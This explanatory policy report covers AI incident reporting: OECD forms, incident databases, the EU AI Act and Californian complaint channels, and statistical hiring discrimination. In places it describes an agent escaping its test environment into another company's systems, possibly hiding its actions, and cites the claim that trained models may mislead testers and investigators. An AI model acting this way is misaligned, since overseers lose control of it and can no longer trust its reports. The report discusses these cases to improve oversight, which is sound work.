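| Other information | 3 | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident |

A report can therefore be complete without a date, a place, or the name of a product or company. This makes sense for a bystander who knows little, but a regulator could do almost nothing with such a report. Perset and colleagues let authorities make more fields mandatory. The submitter information includes an email address and an affiliation, which could deter an employee who wants to remain anonymous.

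#### The chatbot and the escaped agent on one form

Here is how someone might fill in the main fields for two of the earlier cases. Asterisks mark the mandatory ones.

| Field | Companion chatbot | Escaped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description* | Over several weeks, a chatbot encouraged a distressed user's self-harm, and the user went to hospital | During a test, an agent left its closed environment and entered another company's systems |
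| Relation to the AI system* | Contributing factor | Direct cause; possibly also human error in setting up the test |
| Submitter* | The user or a relative | The developer or the other company |
| Supporting material* | Transcripts | Activity logs |
| Severity* | Serious incident | Incident if it did damage; otherwise hazard or serious hazard |
| Type of harm* | Physical; psychological | Economic or property; reputational |
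| Amount of harm | One injury | Cost of the clean-up, if known |
| Breadth of deployment | Widespread | Pilot project is the closest option |
| Task | Chatbot | Goal-driven organisation |
| Autonomy | None: the system only supports a human | High: no human in the loop |

The form works well for indexing reports. An official could search thousands of them for psychological harm or highly autonomous systems and find each case immediately. The categories for causes are also useful because they include harm that an AI system causes by influencing a person's decision, such as when a doctor accepts its wrong recommendation.

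In the chatbot case, the form doesn't record the scale of the problem. Its only entries about numbers are "one injury" and "widespread", and neither shows how many other at-risk users had similar conversations. The form also has only one date, for the first known occurrence, which suits a collision better than weeks of conversation. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template for general-purpose models has separate dates for the start, end and detection of an incident. Without a detection date, nobody could use the OECD's form to measure a delay like the two months Anthropic took to notice its model's false police tip.

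The form has no specific field for most of what made the agent's case alarming: which safeguard failed, whether the agent hid its actions, and how much damage the same abilities could do elsewhere. A reporter can put these in the description, but free text is hard to compare across reports. The severity field does accept several answers, so a careful reporter could tick both "incident" and "serious hazard".

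Near misses create another problem because reporters must select a type of harm even when there was none, so they will presumably tick what might have happened. The OECD monitor already has records like this. Its entry on American plans for AI-equipped military vehicles and drones lists death and injury as types of harm, although it describes no casualties. A total for "physical harm" that includes hazards would mix actual harm with potential harm.

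#### Who uses the framework

The framework does not require anyone to report incidents. Perset and colleagues intend it to complement national rules, and they only encourage authorities to test it. No government or law appears to have adopted it as an official reporting form. Officials from the European Commission and NIST were among the co-chairs of the expert group that developed it, but the Commission then wrote its own templates and NIST helped write separate federal definitions.

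These forms would be hard to merge. The European template for high-risk systems identifies the exact product by its database entry, serial number and software version, according to Sidhu and colleagues, while the OECD's form focuses more on where and how people use the system. The European Commission also leaves definitive causes to a final report, whereas the OECD's form requires the reporter to choose a causal category at the start, which is difficult for someone who has just discovered a problem.

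The OECD itself is the clearest user of the framework and takes many of its own monitor's labels from it. The OECD also plans to let the public submit incidents on the form, but as of December 2026 it was still developing this option.

### Two databases that rely on people

People do much of the work for the AI Incident Database that software does for the OECD's monitor. Contributors send in links, mostly to news articles, and human editors decide whether they describe a distinct incident. By mid-2026, the database had 1,460 incidents, about a tenth as many records as the monitor. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions it had received. Most contributors submit what they come across while reading, so the collection partly reflects the reading habits of a small group.

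Editing has clear advantages for complicated events. The AI Incident Database covers the breach of Hugging Face in a single entry, *Incident 1604*, which gathers 12 reports under a named editor. The entry includes statements by both companies and the editor's dated notes, which continue until a technical reconstruction in late September, two months after the OECD's four-day window closed. The database also groups similar cases as "variants" of a known incident. Unlike other entries, variants don't need prior coverage elsewhere, so a user whose chatbot behaved like one already in the database could add their own experience.

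The human approach produces less consistent labels. Sidhu and colleagues found that the database hosts several classification schemes, because reasonable people may classify an incident differently, but that none has been applied to every entry. The OECD's monitor labels all its new records, though not always correctly.

A third collection, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, also accepts submissions from the public. Under the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, an incident is a "sudden" event that "becomes public" and amounts to a crisis, loss or disruption. Events that could have caused harm but didn't can also qualify, so the repository accepts some near misses, as the AI Incident Database does.

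The definition requires an event to be "sudden" and to become public. The escaped agent fits once someone discloses the escape. A hiring tool that has rejected older applicants for years is harder to call sudden, at least until a lawsuit or news story turns it into a crisis. A near miss that a company conceals completely is not an incident under this definition.

### What never reaches a database

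These collections all depend on published accounts, and this matters more than their differences. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Filter | What has to happen | How a case can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can notice it | Each rejected applicant sees only one rejection |
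| Attribution | Someone recognises the part AI played | A family never learns that the patient was confiding in a chatbot |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | A developer overwrites the agent's logs |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | An agent's escape stays inside the company |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a local newspaper in a small language covers a refused loan |
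| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | The evidence is a statistical disparity with no identifiable decisions |

Moderate biases at each filter can compound into an enormous one, because a case must pass all six to be recorded. Suppose a highly visible harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter and an obscure harm has a 30% chance. About 53% of the visible cases would then get through all six, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the obscure ones. If the two harms were equally common, a database would contain over 700 records of the visible harm for each record of the obscure one.

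Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favour sudden, dramatic events with an obvious link to AI and an English-speaking victim who has the means to complain. A fatal self-driving car crash is likely to appear. The databases are more likely to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language, if nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

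The databases miss some frontier incidents as well as everyday harms. The public learned of OpenAI's internal warnings from May and early July only after the breach of Hugging Face, and the editor's notes on Incident 1604 still begin in July. Once a frontier incident becomes public, however, it attracts a great deal of coverage. The databases can therefore make frontier failures seem to come without warning and discrimination seem rarer than it is.

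More complete incident databases would not solve all of this. For harms that are very common or very private, such as chatbot conversations about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and company data instead.

### What a common vocabulary can join

Shared terms would let officials in Spain and California recognise that they are looking at the same kind of failure, but would not make their incident collections comparable, because each jurisdiction's law determines what goes into them.

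If the European Union and California both adopted the OECD's form, kept their present reporting thresholds and pooled their reports, Europe would contribute some individual injuries linked to chatbots. California would contribute almost none, because its chatbot law requires only yearly statistics. A reader who compared the two could conclude that chatbots are safer in California. The escaped agent would be easy to classify but might never be reported. It would count as an "incident" on the OECD's form if it did damage, but California would not require a report, and whether Europe would is open to dispute.

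The form also would not help the European authorities match a hiring tool vendor's report with the model provider's report on the same discrimination. None of its 29 criteria is a case number or a reference to a related report, and the name of the AI system is optional.

The OECD's vocabulary is most useful as a set of labels that each authority adds to its own, more detailed form. Pooled reports would be much safer to interpret if they also included the date someone detected the incident, a case number that other authorities can cite, and the legal rule that prompted the report. Knowing the legal rule would at least let readers tell whether a gap in the data means that nothing happened or that nobody had to report it.

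## Reports from developers and complaints from affected people

AI incidents are usually noticed by either the company behind the system or a person it has harmed. A company's report about its own system is a self-report, and a report by an affected person, or by someone acting for them, is a complaint. The laws in Europe and the United States set deadlines and penalties for self-reports but are much vaguer about complaints, even though some harm happens where no company can see it.

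### What each side can see

Developers have the logs and the software to search them. Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of automated detection. Filters screen a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and other monitors periodically search the logs. A company with these tools can find failures that no outsider would notice, such as the outage that OpenAI's agents caused inside the company in early July 2026. The tools also produce many alerts, and employees have to separate real incidents from false alarms.

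A developer that finds a failure may still choose not to report it, for fear of lawsuits, fines or bad publicity. EU law gives developers a modest reason to report. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, authorities setting a fine must consider how they learned of the infringement, in particular whether the company told them. Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, does not mention this factor, so developers of the most capable models have less assurance that reporting an infringement will count in their favour.

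Affected people see what happens after the system has produced its output. A chatbot user's family, for example, can know about a hospital stay that appears in no log. But affected people often can't connect the harm to an AI system. Hugging Face, an AI company with its own security staff, detected a breach itself, but even it did not know whose agent was responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A rejected job applicant has far less information, and no single applicant can see a disparity that appears only in aggregate data.

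### Who detects incidents

The most direct evidence comes from a study by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Sidhu and colleagues report its main finding, that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. These people were not necessarily victims, since an engineer who spots a fault also counts. The figure is striking because a cloud provider has good instruments and strong commercial reasons to watch its own service. Automated monitors probably do worse on harms like discrimination or encouragement of self-harm, which don't make a service slow down or stop.

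Evidence from older industries suggests that collecting reports from several sources uncovers more incidents than relying on the best single source. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which healthcare staff helped identify new incidents most often, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also contributed. Drug regulators accept reports from patients as well as doctors for a similar reason.

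In aviation, for example, Dolbeer estimated that the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere.

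If three reporting channels each independently catch half of all incidents, together they miss only one in eight. In practice, channels are rarely independent. A bird strike can leave a dent, remains and several trained witnesses, so if one person forgets to file a report, someone else is likely to file one. But an unfair rejection may be invisible to the applicant, the employer and the vendor alike because nobody has compared the groups, and more channels would do little to reveal it. The people who report bird strikes are also mostly professionals, so the 91% figure is better evidence for collecting reports from many kinds of employee than from the public.

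### A complaint under the AI Act

The earlier example of the Spanish employer shows how a complaint would work in Europe. Suppose the employer's new hiring tool rejects a 56-year-old applicant in 2028, and she suspects it was because of her age.

A person who wants to complain about an employer's decision first needs to know that the employer used AI. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems in the listed areas to inform people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The employer therefore has to tell that person about the tool, but does not have to disclose how it treated anyone else.

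A rejected job applicant can ask the employer why it rejected her. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A useful answer might be that the tool scored her application 41 out of 100, that a long career counted against her, and that the recruiter read only applications above 60. But an employer could try to satisfy the request by saying only that the tool "supported" a human decision based on "overall fit".

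BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's main consumer organisation, argues that an explanation of an AI decision must be good enough for a person to recognise a possible breach of the law. BEUC bases this partly on a data protection ruling by the EU's highest court. An algorithm had rated a woman too unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain why, citing trade secrets among other reasons. The court required the company to explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied.

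That ruling may matter more to the applicant than Article 86, because the article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides a similar right where a company processes personal data, which a hiring tool always does. *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, published by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, describes the new right as a supplement for systems that process no personal data. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the GDPR is likely to limit Article 86's practical effect.

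Article 86 also sets no deadline for an answer. The Act sets maximum fines for breaching a deployer's duties under Article 26, but not for breaching the duty to explain. Member states must still provide penalties for any infringement, so the fine for ignoring her request would depend on Spanish law. BEUC wants a deployer that refuses an explanation to say why within a short, defined period.

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The complaint doesn't have to concern a serious incident, so the applicant can complain about her own rejection without showing that the tool excludes people on a large scale. She would have to point to a breach of the Act, such as the employer never telling her about the tool or having nobody competent overseeing it.

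The authority must take the complaint "into account" in its surveillance work. Under *Organisation, Activities and Obligations of Market Surveillance Authorities*, the chapter of EU product law that governs this work, authorities weigh complaints alongside known hazards, a company's past record and other factors when they decide which products to check. They must have a procedure for following up complaints, but each authority designs its own.

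**The employer's alert.** The applicant may also complain to the employer, which could get faster results. Article 26 requires deployers to pass on serious incidents, but it also applies earlier. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. This amounts to a duty to report hazards, which the provider's duty under Article 73 does not include. A handful of similar complaints from older applicants might be reason enough for the employer to act.

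Her complaint could affect the vendor's deadline. Article 73, as worded on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, counts the 15 days for reporting a serious incident from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. The phrase may cover only cases where the deployer has taken over the reporting. If it applies more widely, an employer that ignores credible complaints could use up the vendor's 15 days before the vendor hears about the incident.

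This route is weak because the employer has reasons to keep quiet. It may have broken discrimination law by using the tool, and alerting the authorities would create a record of when it learned of the problem. Delay also helps the employer. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, so if an applicant complains after seven, the records of her application may no longer exist.

### What the complainant is not entitled to

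Articles 85 and 86 do not entitle the applicant to an investigation of her case, a decision on it, or a copy of any incident report the vendor files. She also gets no compensation under the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act contains no private right of action, so she cannot sue a company simply for breaking it. She can still sue under other laws, most obviously discrimination law. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) casts doubt on two others. It describes EU product liability law as limited to material harm, such as death or destroyed property, and notes that the GDPR provides compensation only for harm from the processing of personal data.

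The GDPR has the established complaint system closest to the AI Act's, and it gives complainants considerably more rights. In *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, Sacchetto and Carrer (2026) contrast the GDPR's detailed rules on complaints, court appeals and compensation with Article 85 of the AI Act, which leaves the procedure to each member state. They recommend that Italy adopt a standard procedure modelled on the GDPR, with an investigation phase and a right to appeal.

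Stronger legal rights may not be enough to get complaints handled. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised the first draft of the AI Act for giving people no right to complain, but it also described data protection law, which did give them that right, as marked by "inaction and paralysis". If an authority lacks the staff to handle complaints, a right of appeal mostly lets people object to the delay.

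Some EU countries had not yet named a contact. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcement. The deadline for designating authorities passed in August 2025, but in April 2026 its list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states, three of them provisional.

The applicant's case has to wait until 2028 because, although Article 85 already applies, the rules for high-risk hiring tools do not start until 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms. Until then, probably nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86. Even afterwards, the exemption for older, unchanged systems could rule out an explanation.

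### Complaints about chatbots and models

The right to complain is more useful in the companion chatbot case, which falls outside the reporting duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), authorities have been enforcing two relevant sets of rules since 2 August 2026. One requires chatbots to tell users that they are not human, and the other bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The user's family could argue that the chatbot broke the ban. A bad conversation alone would not prove this, but the family could bring the case to an authority that might otherwise never hear of it.

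If one company makes both a chatbot and its underlying model, the complaint goes to the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They get a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. With their consent, the office may pass the complaint to a national authority.

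The tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers, including the duty to report serious incidents. So the family cannot use it to complain that the model's developer failed to report the self-harm, even if they have good evidence.

A company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain about that model through a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It may hesitate to accuse a supplier that its product depends on. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the complaint carries the company's name, that the Commission keeps the data for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused developer can obtain access to the file to defend itself.

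Only people with a professional connection to an AI provider, such as employees, contractors and shareholders, can report anonymously. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes the channel for these reports.

### California's public channel

The public can also use the portal through which developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). These reports are confidential, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York's RAISE Act provides for a public channel with the same four questions, as IRMI notes.

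The questions suit developers better than the public. A member of the public has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and say whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. Hugging Face could not have answered the second question on the day it disclosed its breach.

The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack also requires the office to review reports from developers but only permits it to review those from the public. The office's yearly summary covers incidents it has reviewed, so an unreviewed public report would not even be counted. The section that creates the channel doesn't require the office to reply, investigate or tell the company.

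A report from a member of the public could still be valuable if it described a catastrophe or loss of control that a developer was hiding. But few people outside the company would witness such an event. The harms they are likely to see do not qualify, so the office could properly ignore reports from the applicant and the chatbot user's family.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it accepts | Name required | What the sender hears |
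|---|---|---|---|---|
| National authority (EU) | Anyone | Infringements of the AI Act | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |
| AI Office complaints tool | Anyone | Infringements involving systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes | Reference number; notice if out of scope |
| AI Office channel for downstream providers | Companies that build on another company's model | Infringements by the model's provider, including failure to report | Yes | Reference number; notice if out of scope |
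| AI Office whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Suspected breaches of the Act | No | Progress and follow-up questions, through a secure inbox |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | Not among the items the law lists | Nothing that the law requires |

### Open models and agents

All these channels depend on a developer who could look at the logs. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that there is often no such developer. They address New York's RAISE Act, but their argument applies equally to California and Illinois.

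Matias and Zhang first address which models the law covers. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has, because a threshold based on the computing power used in training does not measure what an agent can do once somebody connects it to a browser, a bank account or a company's files. They note that people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

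Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model and run the model on their own computer. The developer never sees the resulting conversations or actions, so it cannot report what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang conclude that reporting has to span the whole supply chain.

Suppose an accounting firm installs an agent that a small software company built on an open-weight model, and the agent emails clients' tax records to the wrong people. The model's developer sees nothing. The software company may get an error message, the firm has the sent emails, and the clients know whose records they received, so each has part of the evidence. Under the RAISE Act, none of them would have to report the incident, because nobody was injured and the firm is not a frontier developer.

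Matias and Zhang's most alarming example is a better argument for good complaint channels than for new duties on suppliers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. A criminal who released one would not file a report, and the model's developer might not know about it, so reports would have to come from victims and the security firms that help them. The figures on agent tools measure how widely people could encounter failures, not how often failures happen.

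If everyone in a chain has to report, each company may also expect another to do it. The EU's rule for high-risk systems partly addresses this with its fallback for cases where the deployer cannot reach the provider. The *Serious incident guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, repeats this fallback. A similar rule for agents could make the business that runs an agent responsible for the first report and require suppliers to answer its questions.

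Matias and Zhang make three further points about the quality of reports:

- Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, can reward them for misleading testers and investigators, and there is no reliable method of preventing this.
- Transparency efforts will be unreliable without standards for incident reports and for the analysis afterwards.
- The RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, so New York should make reporting cheaper and set strong rules on conflicts of interest.

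If the first point is right, investigators should be wary of a model's own account of what it did. Evidence from outsiders, such as the misdirected emails, becomes more valuable because the model did not produce it.

### Unfounded, duplicate and coordinated complaints

The usual objection to complaints is that many will be wrong. Most rejected applicants, for example, were rejected for ordinary reasons, but some will blame the software. One response is to require evidence. The EU's channel for downstream providers requires complaints to be "duly reasoned". *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* cites an EU timber law under which authorities must accept "substantiated concerns" from outside groups and should try to act on them.

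A strict standard of proof works for companies and campaign groups, but it would exclude the people whose reports are hardest to replace. Sacchetto and Carrer's proposed procedure asks complainants to identify the rule the company broke, which an ordinary job applicant may be unable to do. It would be fairer to ask for facts she has, such as the date, the job, the employer's notice about the tool and any explanation she received. BEUC suggests that people request an explanation before complaining, which should produce better-supported complaints. China puts some of this work on companies. According to Wei and Heim, its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to create channels for users to report problems.

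EU authorities only have to take complaints into account, so they can accept thousands without having to decide each one. If every complainant were entitled to an investigation and a ruling, authorities would need many more staff or a much stricter filter. A reasonable compromise would be to guarantee complainants a reply stating whether the authority has used their complaint, but not an investigation.

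Duplicate reports can add useful information, as the air traffic employees' duplicates did by adding details to other people's reports. An authority that received the applicant's complaint and the vendor's incident report would learn more from both than from either alone, provided that it linked them as one incident.

Coordinated complaints are harder to deal with. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that both companies and individuals can complain under Article 85 without having a specific interest in the case. A vendor could therefore file complaints against a rival's hiring tool, or pay others to do so. An advocacy group could ask ten thousand members to send identical complaints.

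A coordinated complaint can still be true. A trade union campaign that collects rejection letters from 500 older applicants may have the first evidence of a pattern that no applicant could see alone. The authority could ask complainants to disclose who helped or paid them, treat identical texts as a single lead, and then request the tool's logs. It could use the logs to check whether the tool rejects older applicants more often, and the result would not depend on how many people complained or why.

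## Discrimination that shows only in statistics

Complaints and self-reports both depend on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong, which may never happen if the harm is visible only in the combined decisions of many organisations. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems whether a single model's harm counts as one incident or thousands when it falls on many people or comes from many separate deployments.

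### Fifty employers and one tool

Suppose fifty employers use the same hiring tool. In one year, each receives 100 applications from people under fifty and 100 from people over fifty, and the two groups are equally qualified. With the tool's help, each employer selects 20 younger applicants and 15 older ones for interviews.

The ratio of the two selection rates is 15% ÷ 20% = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US federal agencies published in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The agencies wrote the rule for race, sex and ethnicity, but the arithmetic is the same for age.

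A gap of five people could easily be luck, though. The usual check has three steps:

1. Find the overall selection rate. The employer selected 35 of 200 applicants, or 17.5%.
2. Work out how far apart the two rates would typically be by chance if the tool treated both groups alike. This is the standard error: √(0.175 × 0.825 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.
3. Divide the actual gap by the standard error. The result, called z, is 0.05 ÷ 0.054 ≈ 0.9.

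A z of 0.9 is too small to rule out luck, since statisticians usually require a value of about 2. Pooling the fifty employers' figures leaves the rates unchanged but shrinks the standard error to about a seventh of its size.

| | One employer | All fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in each group | 100 | 5,000 |
| Selected (younger, older) | 20, 15 | 1,000, 750 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.75 | 0.75 |
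| Standard error | 5.4 points | 0.76 points |
| z | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Chance of a gap this large from an even-handed tool | About 35% | Less than one in ten billion |

At the younger group's rate, employers would have selected 1,000 older applicants. They selected 750, so 250 selections are missing. (If the number of interviews is fixed, equal rates would give each group 875, and the shortfall is 125.)

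The employers rejected 4,250 older applicants. Of these, 250, or about 1 in 17, lost an interview because of the tool, but nobody can identify which ones. Each rejected applicant can say that the tool may have been the reason, but for any one of them it probably was not.

The figures would vary by chance from one employer to another. If the tool's underlying rates were 20% and 15%, about one employer in five would find no gap, or a gap in favour of older applicants. False alarms would be even more common. If the tool selected 17.5% of both groups on average, more than two in five employers of this size would still see a ratio below 0.8 in one direction or the other. A law that required every employer to report a ratio below 0.8 would therefore collect many false alarms and miss some real cases.

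### When it began, who knew and who reports

The tool may have disadvantaged older applicants from its first day, but the disadvantage can be detected statistically only later, and how much later depends on how many employers combine their data. A single employer would need about 460 applicants from each group before this gap produced a z-score of 2, which would take more than four years. The fifty employers together would reach that number in about five weeks. A reporting deadline that runs from when someone becomes aware of the harm therefore has no obvious start date.

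Only someone with results from several employers could become aware of the pattern. Results from five employers would be enough, since their combined z would be 2.1, but companies rarely show one another their rejection figures. The vendor is most likely to have them, but it may see only the scores its tool produced, not the applicants' ages or the employers' final choices. The EU duty also requires at least a likely causal link to the tool. A pooled z of 6.6 rules out luck, but older applicants might be rejected more often for another reason, such as applying more often for senior jobs with fewer places.

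It is also unclear which employer should alert anyone. Each accounts for five of the missing selections, and none has convincing evidence of its own. An authority could merge the reports if all fifty employers reported, but it would have nothing to merge if none did. The problem is worse in Europe, because reports go to the country where the incident occurred. If that is unclear, the European Commission would use the deployer's place of business, so employers in ten countries could end up reporting to ten authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody in the EU has a mandate to consolidate the reports that the AI Act requires from different companies.

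#### Collecting the data

These calculations require knowing which group each applicant belongs to. An employer can usually estimate age from a CV. Ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation are harder to determine, because EU data protection law treats them as special categories that companies may process only under listed exceptions. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, but they must still obtain it. An employer that protects applicants' privacy by not collecting this data may be unable to discover that it discriminates.

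Many US employers ask applicants to volunteer their race and sex on a separate form. Some decline, and if they fare differently from those who answer, the figures will be wrong.

### How far the legal wording stretches

The OECD's definition comes closest to covering this kind of discrimination. It includes a series of events, such as ten thousand decisions by one tool, and also a "circumstance", which fits a lasting disadvantage for older applicants. But the disparity must still violate someone's rights, and statistics alone don't establish that, because an employer may be able to show that the job requires its selection method. The definition also doesn't oblige anyone to report.

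The EU's definition refers only to "an incident or malfunctioning", and the Commission's draft guidance makes these words harder to apply to discrimination that shows only in statistics. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to match the performance stated in the technical documentation. A tool that has favoured younger applicants steadily since its release has not deviated from its usual performance. If the vendor promised similar selection rates for all ages in the documentation, the gap is a malfunction. If the documentation doesn't cover this, the vendor can argue that the tool works as specified, so vendors can reduce what they have to report by promising less. A regulator could answer that the draft also lists misclassifications as incidents, and that a low score for a well-qualified older applicant is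 a misclassification.

The draft's examples leave a similar doubt. The recruitment systems it describes exclude candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, whereas the tool in the worked case excludes nobody, and 750 older people got interviews. A closer example is a credit model that uses applicants' postcodes, which leads to "systemic loan rejections" for people from mostly minority neighbourhoods. That harm is also a pattern, but an engineer could find its cause without comparing any rates. The worked case may have no single cause of this kind.

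The draft's large-scale requirement is also hard to apply. Five thousand older applicants are a large group, but each employer could in good faith count its five missing interviews among the "one-off or minor issues" that *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes as not reportable. But the draft's first stated purpose is an early warning system that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". A vendor that knows the pooled figures should probably report them, while an employer that knows only its own figures probably has nothing to report.

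### Colorado's notification duty

Colorado wrote a duty that suited statistical harm much better, but replaced the law before anyone had tested it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "any condition" in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours an individual or group. Harm to a group could meet this definition without a specific date or a named victim.

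The law required two kinds of notice to the state's attorney general, each within 90 days:

- A deployer had to send one after discovering that its high-risk system had caused algorithmic discrimination.
- A developer had to send one after its own testing showed that a system in use had caused discrimination or was "reasonably likely" to have done so, or after a deployer sent it a credible report. It also had to tell every deployer it knew of.

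In the worked case, an employer with a z-score of 0.9 has not discovered any discrimination. But the vendor, with a pooled z-score of 6.6, has found that discrimination is reasonably likely, so it must tell the attorney general and all fifty employers, none of which could have found the problem alone.

The vendor would still need the pooled figures, but the law did not require employers to send it their results. Employers had to review each system for discrimination at least once a year, but they did this separately, so even a diligent employer would have looked at its own figures of 20 and 15, found nothing conclusive and stopped. Some employers with fewer than fifty staff were exempt from the review, though they still had to report any discrimination they discovered. Because the duty to report covered only "unlawful" discrimination, a company could also avoid reporting by saying that it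 had found a disparity but was not yet persuaded that the disparity broke the law.

#### What happened in 2026

Legislators postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in spring 2026, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reports. Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed he would not enforce the law over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

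By then Governor Jared Polis had signed a replacement, on 14 May (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both laws, called the earlier one "pretty aggressive". The new law drops the duty to notify the attorney general, the impact assessments and the general duty to take care to avoid discrimination, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

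The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not repeal the old duty until 1 January 2027, so companies have been legally required to send notices since 30 June 2026. But only the attorney general can enforce the duty, so it has probably produced few notices, if any.

From January, Colorado will require employers to tell applicants when they use a tool to help decide about them. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must describe the tool's role and explain how to request its name, version and developer. The applicant can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where this is "commercially reasonable". Each of these rights concerns only the decision about one applicant, so none would reveal a gap between groups.

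They could help indirectly, because people rejected by different employers could learn that they had all faced the same version of the same tool. A trade union or lawyer could then assemble the pool of results that no employer has. Discrimination lawsuits remain possible under existing state law, with fault divided between developer and deployer. Companies must keep records for three years, but the law's examples include items such as version numbers and change logs, not selection rates by group.

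The rules are not yet final. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules will appear only shortly before the law takes effect.

Another state trying to revive the notification duty would also face federal opposition. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases that rest on unequal outcomes alone. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July 2026, two months after Polis signed the replacement, a Trump administration proposal still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

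### Periodic data returns

US mortgage lending shows another way to find this kind of harm. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, lenders above a small size report their mortgage applications each year, including the ones they refuse. The record for each application gives the loan amount, the location, the outcome, and the applicant's income, race, ethnicity, sex and age. Lenders must ask for race, ethnicity and sex, but applicants can decline to answer. The government publishes the data with some details removed.

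Lenders file these figures whether or not anyone suspects them of discrimination, so filing is not an admission. The data show a gap but not its cause. For instance, the public version leaves out credit scores, so a lender that refuses Black applicants more often can reply that they had weaker credit. Regulators therefore use the figures to choose which lenders to examine more closely.

New York City has applied a similar idea to hiring since 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must publish the results of a yearly independent audit, including selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. An audit may combine data from several employers. But audits do not have to cover age, and employers post the results on their own websites instead of sending them to a regulator.

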